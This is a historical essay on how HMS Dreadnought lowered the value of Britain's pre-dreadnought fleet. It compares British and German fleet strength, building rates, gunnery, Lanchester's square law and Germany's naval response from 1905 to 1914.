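# HMS Dreadnought and breakthroughs that reset the leader's own advantage

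## Battle fleets and Britain's lead before 1906

HMS Dreadnought was a battleship that Britain's Royal Navy commissioned in 1906. It carried ten heavy guns of one calibre, while most battleships carried four, and its steam turbines made it faster than they were. Navies soon divided their battleships into "dreadnoughts", which followed the new pattern, and older "pre-dreadnoughts", and cared mostly about the dreadnoughts. This was a problem for Britain, which had far more pre-dreadnoughts than any other country. People often say that Britain wiped out its own lead and let Germany, which was building a fleet against it, compete on nearly equal terms. Whether that is right depends a good deal on how large the lead was just before 1906 and what it consisted of.

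### The ships, their price and their age

A battleship of 1900 was a steel ship of very roughly 14,000 tons, with its thickest armour over the engines, the magazines and the main guns. Most navies copied the layout of the British Majestic class of 1895: four heavy guns, usually of 12-inch bore, in two turrets at the bow and stern, and a larger number of lighter guns, typically 6-inch, along the sides. The heavy guns fired slowly, but only they could pierce another battleship's main armour. The lighter ones were there to wreck its unprotected parts and to drive off torpedo boats. Coal-fired steam engines gave a speed of 16 to 18 knots. Naval planners expected fleets of these ships to decide a war at sea by fighting each other, so anyone who wanted to compare two navies began by counting battleships. (The wider term "capital ship" covers battleships and also battlecruisers, a faster and more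 thinly armoured type that arrived after 1906.)

Battleships were expensive and getting more so. In July 1906 Edmund Robertson, who spoke for the Admiralty (the navy's ministry) in the House of Commons, said that the Collingwood, "a great ship of her time", had cost something like £700,000 a little over twenty years earlier, while Dreadnought cost £1,800,000 (*Navy Estimates 1906-7*, in Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates). A typical battleship of 1900 cost somewhere between the two. Robertson also put that year's spending on all unfinished warships at about £9.25 million, so a single Dreadnought cost about a fifth of a year's construction money, though the navy spread the bill over the two years that building took.

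Two years was quick for building a battleship or large cruiser. In 1907, American naval intelligence estimated that Britain, Germany and Japan took two to three years, the United States three to four, and France, Italy and Russia at least four, according to figures in Scientific American's *Warship Tonnage of the Principal Naval Powers*.

Officials comparing fleets had to choose an age at which to stop counting a battleship, and they chose 20 or 25 years. A parliamentary return in Hansard (1907) included first-class battleships under 25 years old, while one that the Commons ordered two years later, in Hansard (1909), excluded any battleship launched more than 20 years earlier. By 1910 the German fleet laws also counted only battleships under 20 years old, according to a British minister's summary in Hansard (1910).

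No country could build a battle fleet in even five years, because a fleet was the product of two decades of budgets. The fleet was a stock, meaning what a competitor has already accumulated and can use now. The other quantity that matters is the building rate, the number of ships of the current best type that a competitor adds each year. If every ship serves for *L* years and a navy starts *r* ships a year, the fleet eventually settles at *r* × *L* ships. To keep 38 battleships that are all under 20 years old, a navy has to start about 1.9 a year. If it keeps them for 25 years, it needs to start only about 1.5.

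Politicians already thought in these terms. In a May 1889 speech recorded in Hansard, one MP estimated that the British fleet would be worth £39.5 million by 1895 on existing spending, and that the government's new programme would raise this to £49.5 million. He saw a drawback, because a more valuable fleet also loses more value each year. He gave no rate in that passage, but if ships last 20 years and wear out evenly, a fleet worth £49.5 million loses about £2.5 million a year. A large fleet is hard for a rival to match quickly, but at that rate the country would have to spend about £2.5 million a year on new ships just to maintain the fleet's value.

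### The two-power standard

Britain paid because it had little choice. By 1900 imported food supplied 58% of its people's calories, and its industry relied on imported materials and exports. Robertson told the Commons in 1906 that a country with such enormous commerce stood in "a peculiar danger", since an enemy could legally capture or destroy its merchant ships. Arthur Lee, who was attacking Robertson's economies from the opposition benches, went further and said that Britain was the only country whose existence depended on sea power. The two men disagreed about how many ships to build, but they agreed that Britain depended on the sea.

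The government had responded to that dependence in 1889 by setting a target for the navy's strength, backed by the Naval Defence Act. Lord Salisbury, the Prime Minister, told the Lords that the Act would put £21.5 million into the navy, £10 million of it for ships from private yards (Hansard, *Naval Defence Bill*). His naval minister, Lord George Hamilton, said that by 1894 the British navy was to equal any two foreign navies combined in fighting power, a target known as the two-power standard (Hansard, *British and Foreign Navies*). In December 1893 Hamilton, by then out of office, called the standard "a cardinal part of the policy of this country" and said the two powers he had in mind were France and Russia (Hansard).

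The two-power standard was loosely defined. In 1889 ministers spoke of any two navies in the world, while Hamilton's 1893 version covered only the two strongest in Europe. The difference mattered little until the United States had a large fleet, which it was quickly acquiring by 1905. The standard also left open what to count. In November 1906 the Prime Minister, Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, called it a "rough and ready standard" and assured the House that the navy stood above it (Hansard, 1906).

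### Counting the fleets

The best official figures for the years just before Dreadnought come from a parliamentary return of 1903. Hopkins and Bond reprinted it in *Relative Strength In Materiel Principal Navies*, with corrections to the end of that year. The last column below shows how many battleships each country started from 1900 to 1904. Those figures come from an answer that Ernest Pretyman, Robertson's predecessor, gave in Hansard (1905) to a question that did not cover the United States.

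| Navy | First-class battleships in existence, 1 January 1904 | Second-class battleships | Battleships started, 1900–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 49 | 4 | 13 |
| France | 20 | 9 | 6 |
| Germany | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| Russia | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| United States | 12 | 1 | – |

Britain had 49 first-class ships to Germany's 14, a lead of 3.5 to 1. It also comfortably met its two-power standard, since France and Russia together had 32 and France and Germany 34. Hamilton had framed the standard against the French and Russian navies, but in May 1905 the Japanese navy "practically annihilated" the Russian fleet at the battle of Tsushima, as The Spectator's *News of the Week* reported at the time.

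The 3.5 ratio somewhat overstates Britain's lead, because the British list included a fair number of old or worn-out ships. Sir Charles Dilke, an MP who followed naval matters closely, asked why the Collingwood, launched in 1882, still counted as first-class. Pretyman replied, in Hansard's *Classification of Battleships*, that it was hard to reclassify a ship while it stayed on the fighting list. He added that Germany, Japan and the United States had no large battleships from before 1893, so their totals included no ships that old. In July 1906 another MP, Carlyon Bellairs, pointed out in Hansard (1906) that the latest return listed as first-class five battleships that the Admiralty had described some months earlier as three-quarters worn out. Robertson answered that the return classified them "as heretofore". If those five were among the 49, the useful British total was 44 and the ratio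 a little over 3 to 1.

Other measures give a similar figure. By the American count, which left out most ships over 20 years old, Britain had 1,633,116 tons of warships in June 1907 and Germany had 529,032, a ratio of 3.1 to 1. A 1908 newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers, put British naval spending in 1905 at nearly three times Germany's.

The balance was different for ships ready to fight. Winston Churchill, then naval minister, gave Parliament a list by name of the battleships in full commission on 1 April 1905 (Hansard, 1913). Britain had 32 with full crews and Germany had 16, a lead of about 2 to 1, though 14 is arguably the fairer German figure because two of the 16 were parent ships for reserve groups. All the German ships were at home, while eight of the British ships were in the Mediterranean and five were in China. Churchill counted the other 19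 as in "home waters", but seven of them belonged to the Atlantic station at Gibraltar. That left 12 fully manned British battleships within easy reach of Germany across the North Sea that day, with seven more a few days' steaming away.

The count Pretyman gave in May 1904 was the least favourable to Britain, but it is a weak basis for alarm. His totals covered all battleships "built and building" (Hansard, 1904). Britain had gone from 70 in 1900 to 65, while France and Germany together had gone from 57 to 74, which put Britain below the two-power standard. The British total shrank because the navy was clearing out old ships. Second- and third-class vessels fell from 23 to six over the same years, while the rest rose from 47 to 59. The Franco-German 74 must have included many lesser ships, since the two countries had only 34 first-class battleships in service between them.

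Britain seems to have led Germany by roughly three to one in ships worth having and two to one in ships with full crews.

### What Tirpitz was trying to do

Germany was a minor naval power until the late 1890s. Alfred von Tirpitz, an admiral who took over the Imperial Naval Office in 1897, changed that with laws that bound the Reichstag, the German parliament, to a fleet of a fixed size. The navy law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships. The law of 1900 doubled the number to 38 and spread the work over nearly two decades. A fixed programme suited Tirpitz because building up a fleet depends on adding ships every year, and he did not want to fight for the money each time.

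*Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker 2015) describes the aim as two German capital ships for every three British. Tirpitz's reasoning, which historians call the risk theory, was roughly that Britain had to guard an empire and could never bring its whole navy into the North Sea. A German fleet two-thirds the size of the British navy would therefore have a real chance in a defensive battle against the ships Britain could send. Even if Britain won, it would lose so many ships that France and Russia could then threaten it. A sensible British government would avoid the fight and, ideally for Germany, make concessions to it as an equal world power. The fleet was meant to deter Britain and give Germany leverage without ever being able to beat the Royal Navy outright.

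The plan depended on Britain keeping its fleet scattered, continuing to fear France and Russia, and not building more ships, none of which Germany controlled. By the end of 1905 the first two conditions were already failing. Britain had settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904, Japan had defeated the Russian fleet, and Admiral Sir John Fisher, the new professional head of the Royal Navy, was bringing battleships home. *The British and German Navies*, on Papers Past, summarises an article by a British writer named Hurd, who counted 43 battleships in the "near seas" in the autumn of 1905, against 28 a year before. His count is much looser than Churchill's, and he plainly admired the Admiralty, but his verdict that Germany's naval position was "well nigh hopeless" for the present was reasonable given where the fleets were.

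The building rates gave Tirpitz more hope. Between 1900 and 1904 Britain started 13 battleships, or 2.6 a year, and Germany started 10, or two a year. Over 20 years, the British rate yields a fleet of 52, about what Britain already had, and the German rate yields 40, nearly three times what Germany had. If both countries had kept building at these rates, the ratio between the fleets would have drifted from 3.5 to 1 towards 1.3 to 1 as old ships were retired, even without a new type of ship. But Germany planned to slow down. Its authorised schedule, given in Pretyman's answer, was two battleships a year from 1905 to 1909 and mostly one a year after that, 20 in all by 1917. That averages 1.5 a year, just enough to maintain 38 ships that each serve for 25 years. Against an unchanged British rate, it leads to a ratio of about 1.7 to 1, close to Tirpitz's target of two German ships to three British,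 or 1.5 to 1. That target was therefore within reach on paper, provided that Britain did not raise its own building rate for a generation.

Bönker notes that until well after 1906 British naval planners were more concerned with France and Russia, the empire and saving money than with Germany. But Britain had a richer treasury and a larger shipbuilding industry than Germany, and it could start four or five battleships a year if it became alarmed.

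In 1905, Britain was more than three times as strong as Germany in first-class ships already built but only 1.3 times as strong in ships being started, so most of its lead lay in its existing fleet. Ordinary ageing would have worn that fleet down over about twenty years, leaving plenty of time to respond. A new type of ship that outclassed the old ones could do so within a few years, and the country with the largest fleet would be the most affected. How much of the lead remained would depend on how useful the old battleships still were beside the new type, and on how fast each country could build more of the new ships.

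## How the new design devalued older battleships

Dreadnought could fire twice as many heavy guns at a target as the typical battleship of 1905 and, at 21 knots, was about three knots faster. Estimates of what the older ships were worth after that vary widely. According to the BBC's *How the Dreadnought sparked the 20th Century's first arms race*, Dreadnought "reset every navy almost to zero". Dreadnought's design, simple arithmetic and the record of the older ships in the First World War all suggest that those ships kept more of their value than that.

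### Eight heavy guns against four

Dreadnought had ten 12-inch guns in five twin turrets. Three turrets stood on the centreline and could swing to either side. The other two stood on opposite sides of the ship and only one could fire to each side, so a broadside used eight guns. Each gun fired an 850 lb shell, so the full broadside weighed 6,800 lb, twice what the 12-inch guns of an older British ship could fire. Dreadnought had no 6-inch guns, and its only other guns were 27 light 12-pounders to fight off torpedo boats.

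In a debate published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1906), critics of leaving out the 6-inch guns argued that many small shells would score more hits than a few large ones and could wreck important parts of any practical battleship. Supporters of the new type replied that 12-inch guns were accurate enough at long range to cripple most of the lighter guns before those guns came close enough to matter. The two sides therefore disagreed mostly about the range at which fleets would fight.

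Battle ranges were growing. At the Yalu in 1894, Japanese and Chinese ships did most of their fighting at about 2,200 yards. By 1903 the US Navy was ordering torpedoes that could run 4,000 yards, and a year later its Naval War College was studying how ranges of 7,000 to 8,000 yards would affect tactics. Battleships that came close would risk a torpedo hit. In August 1904, at the Battle of the Yellow Sea, Russian and Japanese battleships hit each other at around 14,000 yards, much farther than their rangefinders could measure. William Pakenham, a British captain observing from the Japanese side, reported that 12-inch fire made such an impression that 10-inch shells passed unnoticed.

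Long range favours heavy guns because air resistance slows light shells faster, so they hit with less force and are harder to aim. The usual argument for lighter guns had been their faster rate of fire, but heavy guns were catching up. A 12-inch gun of 1895 might fire once in four minutes, while two rounds a minute was normal by 1902.

### Why a single calibre helped

At long range, a gunner had to raise the barrel by an amount that depended on the distance, which kept changing because both ships were moving. Rangefinders gave only a rough figure, so an officer high on the mast watched where the shells fell. The guns added range if the splashes were short of the target and reduced it if they were beyond. When 12-inch, 9.2-inch and 6-inch guns all fired together, the officer couldn't easily tell which splash came from which gun, and he might correct the wrong ones. With a single calibre, he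 could use every splash for the same correction.

Most accounts say the all-big-gun ship was adopted because the splashes of different calibres were hard to tell apart, but this is probably partly hindsight. Some historians hold that fire control in 1905 was too primitive for gunners to correct salvoes by their splashes, and confusion between splashes hardly appears in the designers' arguments. The Committee on Designs, which Fisher appointed in January 1905, had a different reason. Guns of different calibres need different range settings for the same target, so a ship with a mixed armament needs a separate control system for each type. The naval writer Fred T. Jane, who founded the yearbook *Fighting Ships*, took a similar view in *The British Battle Fleet* (1915). He wrote that the King Edward VII class, which carried 12-inch, 9.2-inch and 6-inch guns, had shown that controlling two calibres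 from one position was "a practical impossibility".

The number of guns mattered too. If each gun fires twice a minute, a ship with eight guns can fire four of them every 15 seconds and watch where the shells land, while a ship with four guns can do this only every 30 seconds. The eight-gun ship therefore finds the range sooner and can then fire twice as many shells.

Dreadnought was not especially good at long-range shooting in its first years. It had modern instruments, including a nine-foot rangefinder, a mechanical calculator and electrical links to the turrets, but its foremast stood behind the forward funnel, so the spotting platform sat in hot smoke. In 1907 the navy tested a similar arrangement by firing at an old battleship, Hero. Two shells hit the spotting platform, and a splinter cut the voice pipe and all the wiring on the mast. Dreadnought did not get a thorough upgrade until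 1912–13. Navies could also fit better instruments to older battleships, so those ships shared some of the benefits of improved gunnery.

### What three extra knots were worth

Dreadnought was the first large warship to use steam turbines, in which steam spins a bladed shaft. Earlier battleships had piston engines. The committee chose turbines because they would save about 1,100 tons. On trials in October 1906, the ship reached 21.6 knots over a measured mile, slightly above the 21 knots its designers had planned.

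Dreadnought was three knots faster than most older battleships, and its advantage was greater over a long voyage. According to 1914-1918-online's *Dreadnought, HMS* (2016), the older ships' piston engines couldn't run at full speed for long without risking a breakdown. Early in 1907 Dreadnought averaged 19 knots from Trinidad to Portsmouth, faster than most older battleships could go even in a short burst.

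In a straight chase, a fleet with a three-knot advantage gained about 100 yards a minute. The slower fleet couldn't bring its 6-inch guns into range if the faster fleet turned away, and it couldn't escape if the faster fleet wanted to fight. The faster fleet could stay at a distance that suited its 12-inch guns.

Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American naval officer and the best-known writer on sea power of his day, argued that speed was worth less than fighting power. In a paper summarised by The Spectator (1906), he pointed out that battleships fight in groups, so the slowest ship sets the speed of the others, and in action the group slows further to stay with a damaged ship. Royal Navy war games in 1902 had produced much the same result, according to an unsigned article on the website Weapons and Warfare. Fisher disagreed, citing Tsushima, where the faster Japanese fleet had steamed across the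 head of the Russian line. Mahan was clearly right about a single ship, because Dreadnought would have had to slow to 18 knots or less in a line with older battleships. Its guns were useful from the first day, but its speed would help in a fleet action only when Britain had a whole squadron of such ships.

Dreadnought's armour was no improvement. The main belt was 11 inches thick, though the committee might have chosen 12 inches if it had not been trying to save weight. According to Navypedia, an online reference on warships, the belt was completely under water when the ship carried a full load of coal, leaving only a strip of 8-inch armour about 1.2 metres high to protect the side. Protection against flooding was better, because the designers fitted solid internal bulkheads and extra armour around the magazines.

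The hardest comparison for Dreadnought is with the two Lord Nelson-class ships, the last British pre-dreadnoughts, begun only five months earlier.

| | Lord Nelson class | Dreadnought |
|---|---|---|
| Keel laid | May 1905 | October 1905 |
| In service | 1908 | December 1906 |
| Normal displacement | about 15,400 tons | 18,120 tons |
| Heavy guns | four 12-inch, ten 9.2-inch | ten 12-inch |
| Heavy guns on one side | four 12-inch, five 9.2-inch | eight 12-inch |
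| Weight of that broadside | about 5,300 lb | 6,800 lb |
| Thickest belt armour | 12 inches | 11 inches |
| Engines and design speed | piston, 18 knots | turbine, 21 knots |
| Cost | about £1.54 million | about £1.8 million |

Dreadnought's broadside was only 28% heavier than a Lord Nelson's, and the ship cost about a sixth more. Its advantage was much greater than these figures suggest at ranges where 9.2-inch guns seldom hit, but not much greater at closer range. Most battleships in service in 1906 were weaker than the Lord Nelsons, with 6-inch guns instead of 9.2-inch.

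### How Portsmouth built it so quickly

Portsmouth Dockyard began stockpiling material and making parts for Dreadnought in May 1905, five months before it laid the keel. The designers had simplified the hull and kept to a few standard sizes of steel plate. The workforce soon grew from about 1,100 men to 3,000, who worked 69 hours a week instead of the 48 that had been normal on earlier ships. The yard laid the keel on 2 October 1905 and had most of the middle deck beams in place within a week. King Edward VII launched the ship on 10 February 1906. It went to sea for trials on 3 October 1906, a year and a day after the yard laid the keel, and the navy commissioned it that December.

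Dreadnought took about 19 months from the first work in May 1905 to commissioning. The popular claim that Portsmouth built her in a year is true only of the time from keel-laying to trials. Nineteen months was still fast, as Navypedia gives an average of 31 months for battleships at Portsmouth and 22 months for Majestic. The yard put in about 6,000 man-weeks before October 1905, which is only two weeks' work for 3,000 men, so the early labour can't explain much of the saving. Having the steel ready and working very long hours probably explain more. Jane called the speed and secrecy in large part "a theatrical display".

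Several reference works have details of Dreadnought's construction wrong. 1914-1918-online says the keel was laid in February 1906, which was the month of the launch. Jane gives December 1905 and says the ship was complete ten months later. The enthusiasts' website Naval Gazing has the correct date of 2 October 1905.

1914-1918-online and Navypedia also repeat a story that Dreadnought used guns or turrets intended for other ships, which Navypedia identifies as the two Lord Nelsons. But the navy did not order Dreadnought's guns and turrets until July 1905. The manufacturers more likely finished them ahead of those for the Lord Nelsons, which may be one reason those two ships were not finished until 1908.

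### How many old ships equalled a new one

According to Naval Gazing, Dreadnought had about the same long-range firepower as almost any two ships afloat. Higher estimates described other ships. In 1915 Jane wrote that a design by the Italian naval architect Vittorio Cuniberti, which Jane's yearbook had published in 1903, would have the power of "two or three normal battleships". People often attribute to the yearbook a similar estimate of Dreadnought, but Cuniberti's ship was to have twelve 12-inch guns, 12-inch armour and a speed of 24 knots, all better than Dreadnought's. In American war games that began in 1903, a ship with twelve 11-inch or 12-inch guns was equal to three or more conventional ones, but it also had more guns than Dreadnought.

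Even if this is right, Dreadnought wasn't necessarily as good as two older ships, because an enemy would have to sink both of them. In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model that takes account of this, now known as his square law.

Suppose that *N* new ships fight *M* old ones. Each new ship puts old ships out of action at a rate *a*, and each old ship puts new ones out of action at a rate *b*. The old fleet then shrinks at the rate *aN* and the new fleet at the rate *bM*. As the battle goes on, *aN*² and *bM*² both fall, and they fall equally fast (each at the rate 2*abNM*), so the difference between them never changes. The side with the larger figure at the start wins, and the two sides are evenly matched if

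*aN*² = *bM*², or *M*/*N* = √(*a*/*b*).

If the quality ratio *a*/*b* is *q*, one new ship is worth √*q* old ones. The number of ships is squared because a larger fleet does more damage and also spreads the enemy's fire over more ships.

The quality ratio, *q*, is the new ship's advantage in hitting power multiplied by its advantage in toughness. One new ship is worth √*q* old ones, so an old ship's residual value, its worth as a fraction of a new one, is 1/√*q*. If the new ship hits twice as hard but is no tougher, *q* is 2, it is worth 1.41 old ships, and the residual value is 0.71. If it is also twice as tough, *q* is 4, it is worth two old ships, and the residual value is 0.5. To be worth three old ships, it would need a *q* of 9, for instance by being three times better at both, and the residual value would be 0.33.

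For example, suppose 10 new ships, each with twice the hitting power of an old one, fight 20 old ships, so that each side can fire 80 heavy guns. The new ships' figure is 2 × 10² = 200 and the old ships' is 20² = 400. The old fleet wins and has about 14 ships left (the square root of the remaining 200). The battle would have been about even if the new ships had faced only 14 old ones.

I think it is reasonable to credit Dreadnought with twice the hitting power of a recent battleship with four 12-inch guns, at a range where the older ship's 6-inch guns were useless. I would not count it as twice as tough, because its belt was thinner and sat low in the water. That makes the older ship worth about 0.7 of a dreadnought. A Lord Nelson could be worth nearly 0.9 if all its 9.2-inch guns were hitting. Ships from the mid-1890s were worth less because their heavy guns fired more slowly. If such a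 ship managed only one round per gun every four minutes, Dreadnought would fire 16 times as many heavy shells, and the old ship would be worth only a quarter of it. That is a worst case, since a gun firing at long range often had to wait for its last shell to land before firing again.

Lanchester's model assumes that every ship can fire at the enemy and that both sides stay and fight. The second assumption may not hold when older ships face a faster fleet, which could leave the battle.

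### What the old battleships did in the war

The closest thing to a direct test came in the Black Sea. Germany had transferred the battlecruiser Goeben, which had ten 11-inch guns and could easily outrun any pre-dreadnought, to the Turkish navy. In November 1914 it met five Russian pre-dreadnoughts in fog off the Crimea. Both sides scored hits in a short exchange, and Goeben broke away. Russian pre-dreadnoughts hit it again off the Bosphorus in May 1915, and it withdrew again. These fights were brief and confused, but they fit the estimate that a ship like Goeben was worth about two old ones and should not take on four or five. The Russians could not catch it, however, so they could not use their numbers to sink it.

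Slow speed was a more serious handicap in the open ocean. In late 1914 the British admiral Christopher Cradock was hunting a German cruiser squadron off South America, and he left the old battleship Canopus behind because it was too slow to keep up. The Germans sank two of his cruisers at Coronel on 1 November. Five weeks later the battlecruisers Invincible and Inflexible chased down the same squadron near the Falkland Islands and destroyed most of it. Canopus, aground in the harbour as a makeshift fort, fired the first shots, but it could do so only because the Germans had come within range.

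Britain and France found the most work for their old battleships at the Dardanelles, the strait leading to Constantinople. On 18 March 1915 they sent 18 capital ships against the Turkish forts, 16 of them pre-dreadnoughts, including both Lord Nelsons. Mines sank three of the old ships that day. Torpedoes sank three more in May, among them Majestic, whose layout most navies had once copied. Commanders could take such risks because they did not need these ships in the North Sea. Mines were dangerous to new battleships as well, and one had sunk the British dreadnought Audacious in October 1914. The old ships still had value outside fleet battles, because they could bombard forts and support landings while the dreadnoughts stayed at home to watch the German fleet.

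The one large fleet battle of the war was Jutland, on 31 May and 1 June 1916. Britain brought 37 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers and Germany brought 21, according to 1914-1918-online. Germany also brought six pre-dreadnoughts under Rear Admiral Franz Mauve, each with four 11-inch guns and a design speed of 18 knots. If each was worth half a dreadnought, the squadron would, on paper, have usefully cut the British advantage from 1.76:1 to 1.54:1.

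Germany's six pre-dreadnoughts did little at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. When the German commander, Reinhard Scheer, ordered a chase at full speed in the afternoon, they fell behind. Towards nightfall they came between the damaged German battlecruisers and the British ones pursuing them, which gave the German battlecruisers some cover. The British scored several hits, the Germans could barely see their targets, and the squadron's commander, Franz Mauve, soon turned away. During the night British destroyers torpedoed one of the six, Pommern, which blew up, killing its whole crew of more than 800.

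Britain had no pre-dreadnoughts at Jutland. The King Edward VII class had served with the main fleet for most of the war until then, but the Admiralty had recently moved them to the Thames estuary to guard the coast against German raids. Dreadnought missed the battle because it was being refitted, and that July it joined the old ships in the Thames as their flagship.

Jutland is a harsh test of what a pre-dreadnought was worth in 1906, because by 1916 the newest dreadnoughts were much more powerful than the original. I think a recent pre-dreadnought was worth between 0.5 and 0.7 of a Dreadnought in a gunnery battle that both sides were willing to fight. It was worth much less in a fleet that needed to move at 20 knots, but it still had some value in almost every other role. When Scheer next took his fleet to sea in force, in August 1916, he left Mauve's squadron of pre-dreadnoughts behind.

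## How Germany answered and how the balance moved, 1905 to 1914

When Dreadnought appeared, a recent battleship lost roughly a third to a half of its value, but a shipyard lost almost none. The slipways, gun factories, trained crews and tax revenue that had produced the old fleets could also produce new ones. These are carry-over assets, resources that keep their value through a reset (a breakthrough that sharply lowers the value of everyone's existing stock). Germany's chance of gaining from the reset depended largely on how its carry-over assets compared with Britain's, and Britain was ahead in nearly all of them.

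### Yards, guns, crews and a canal

Germany had to compete with Britain, which had "by far the strongest shipbuilding industry in the world", a phrase quoted in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), a study of how countries copy each other's weapons. A battleship's gun mountings, the machinery that turned the turrets and lifted the shells, could take longer to make than its hull. Two private firms, Vickers and Armstrong, made nearly all the Royal Navy's heavy mountings, and three shipbuilders had set up the Coventry Ordnance Works to compete with them. Dreadnought's 12-inch guns were the same model as those of the Lord Nelson class, so the gun makers could keep using their existing tools.

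Britain could also reuse its crews. A dreadnought needed 700 to 800 men, about as many as a pre-dreadnought, so the navy could lay up an old ship and move most of its crew to a new one. In 1905 Britain was spending nearly three times as much on its navy as Germany, and by 1914 it had 209,000 naval personnel to Germany's 79,000.

Germany also had assets that carried over to the building of dreadnoughts. Krupp made excellent armour and guns, and four yards built the first four German dreadnoughts. But the locks and docks were too small, and so was the Kiel Canal. Germany had opened the canal in 1895 so that its warships could move between the Baltic and the North Sea without going round Denmark, saving about 460 km. The canal's original locks were 25 metres wide, while Nassau, the first German dreadnought to enter service, was 26.9 metres wide.

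Tirpitz had foreseen this problem and kept his last pre-dreadnoughts, the Deutschland class, fairly small because larger ships would have forced him to widen the canal. After 1906 he had to widen it. Engineers began the work in 1907, doubled the width of the canal bed from 22 to 44 metres and built larger locks at both ends. Emperor Wilhelm II opened the new locks in June 1914. The usual figure for the cost is about 242 million marks, more than the original canal had cost and enough to pay for six more ships like Nassau.

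Until the summer of 1914, German dreadnoughts had to go round Denmark to move between the Baltic and the North Sea because they were too big for the Kiel Canal. This mattered less since the enlarged canal was ready just before the war began. The more serious loss was the money, which Germany spent to regain the use of a canal it already had.

Britain's old docks were still useful after Dreadnought appeared in 1906, but they also limited the size of its new ships. Admiral John Jellicoe, who commanded the British fleet at Jutland, later complained that they had restricted the width of British battleships. The navy started a new base at Rosyth, on Scotland's east coast, in 1909, but its docks were not ready when war broke out. Germany was building new docks anyway and could make them as wide as it liked. Its Kaiser class of 1912 was about 29 metres wide, against 27 for the British Orion class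 of the same year, and the extra width left more room for protection against mines and torpedoes.

### The German reply, 1905 to 1908

Early in 1905 the German naval attaché in London reported that Britain was planning a new class of battleship. German designers were already considering a similar ship. According to the reference article *SMS Nassau*, they had heard, wrongly, that the Lord Nelsons would carry ten 10-inch guns as a secondary armament, and by March 1905 they had an approved design with a uniform battery of eight 11-inch guns. By January 1906 the design had grown to twelve guns.

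Gilli and Gilli are harsher on the German navy. They write that its yards went on developing obsolete designs until late 1905, two years after learning of the all-big-gun idea, and that the navy ignored intelligence about Dreadnought. Both accounts can be true, since the navy had an all-big-gun design on paper while its yards were still building the Deutschland class. They laid the keel of the last one, Schleswig-Holstein, in August 1905. Tirpitz was reluctant to build bigger ships, which meant a bigger canal and a harder fight for money in the Reichstag, and this probably explains the delay better than a lack of ideas.

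Tirpitz consulted his advisers over the summer and decided in the autumn to match the British ships, without consulting the chancellor, the foreign ministry or the treasury. The bill he took to the Reichstag would have raised spending by about 35% over the law of 1900, and several parties opposed it because the government was already running a deficit. The Moroccan crisis, in which Britain backed France against Germany, helped him by stirring up national feeling, and the Reichstag passed an amended version in May 1906.

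The 1906 law added six large cruisers but no battleships. Tirpitz already had legal authority to start two battleships a year, and the fleet laws fixed the number of ships but not their size, so what he needed was more money for each ship. Soon afterwards the Reichstag voted funds for two 18,000-ton battleships, a 15,000-ton cruiser and the work on the canal. Bönker describes the result as a programme of three large ships a year. Under the existing law, Germany could replace each planned pre-dreadnought with a dreadnought if the Reichstag paid the higher price.

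Each Nassau-class ship cost about 37.5 million marks, according to Weapons and Warfare, or about £1.8 million, the same as Dreadnought. A Deutschland had cost about 24 million marks. The new type therefore raised the cost of a German battleship by more than half, while Dreadnought had cost Britain only about a sixth more than a Lord Nelson.

The change of design also delayed German building. History of War's *Nassau class battleships* describes a gap in German battleship building between Schleswig-Holstein in 1905 and the summer of 1907. In those roughly 22 months, Britain laid down Dreadnought, three battlecruisers and three more dreadnoughts. Nassau entered service in October 1909, 34 months after Dreadnought, and by then Britain had seven ships of the new types. History of War gives the class a building time of three years, which is about right for the two slowest ships, Rheinland and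 Posen, but Nassau took only 26 months.

Germany also made an expensive mistake in these months. It believed that the new British cruisers would carry 9.2-inch guns, and in February 1907 it began building Blücher in response, with twelve 8.2-inch guns. The British ships, the first battlecruisers, each had eight 12-inch guns, so Blücher was outclassed before it was finished.

Nassau was a respectable but in some ways cautious copy of Dreadnought. It had twelve 11-inch guns and, like Dreadnought, could fire eight of them to either side, but its shells were lighter. Its broadside weighed about 5,300 lb, roughly the same as a Lord Nelson's, against Dreadnought's 6,800 lb. It still had piston engines and was a knot or two slower. Its armour was nearly 12 inches at its thickest, slightly thicker than Dreadnought's.

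In 1908 Tirpitz raised the building rate without asking for a much larger fleet. The laws now provided for 38 battleships, each to serve for 25 years, and 20 large cruisers, each to serve for 20. To keep up that fleet, Germany had to start about 2.5 ships a year. The law of 1908 cut the battleships' service life to 20 years, which raised the figure to 2.9. It also made a batch of old ships due for replacement immediately, and Tirpitz used this to justify starting four capital ships a year from 1908 to 1911. He assured the emperor that the bill would look small and harmless, but the British saw that Germany was about to start twice as many capital ships in 1908 as Britain was.

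### Why Germany could copy the ship so quickly

Gilli and Gilli use Dreadnought as their example of a weapon that a rival could easily imitate. They argue that imitation pays only if the imitator can enter the industry at low cost and the inventor's know-how spreads, and that both conditions held around 1900. A machine tool that made sewing machines could also make car parts, and engineers could write down most of what they knew, so an industrial country mainly needed capital and large factories. Modern weapons depend on skills that are hard to write down and that sit in large organisations. Gilli and Gilli argue that this is why China was still struggling to match the American F-22 fighter twenty years after it began trying.

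They list handicaps that make Germany a harder case for their theory. Germany had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876 and had little more than a decade of experience with modern ones. Tirpitz had obstructed research on turbines, and until 1910 the navy designed its fire control, the instruments for aiming at a distant moving ship, for ranges of only about 6,000 yards. Germany still copied the type in three to five years. By 1910–11 German companies without foreign partners were making good turbines, and in tests after 1907 the navy found that its new fire-control instrument worked about as well as a leading British one.

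Some of their evidence is weaker than their conclusion. They say that German armour was better because 6 inches of Krupp plate stopped as much as 8 inches of British Harvey plate. But Britain had been using Krupp's process for years by 1906, and Dreadnought's belt was Krupp armour. Germany also adopted turbines more slowly than their summary suggests. It put them in a battlecruiser in 1910, but its first battleships with turbines entered service only in 1912, almost six years after Dreadnought. They report that 2.45% of British and 2.3% of German heavy shells hit at Jutland, while the commonly quoted figures are about 2.75% and 3.4%. Either pair supports the claim that the two fleets were roughly equal in technology by 1916.

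The American military scholar Robert Farley objected that Dreadnought was easy to copy because it rearranged existing technologies, whereas stealth needed new research. Gilli and Gilli replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that even a rearrangement is hard for established firms to copy, because it disrupts what they know how to do. They added that some of the parts were quite new. Turbines dated from 1884 but were not fit for warships until the late 1890s, and the navy did not settle on its main fire-control system until 1913.

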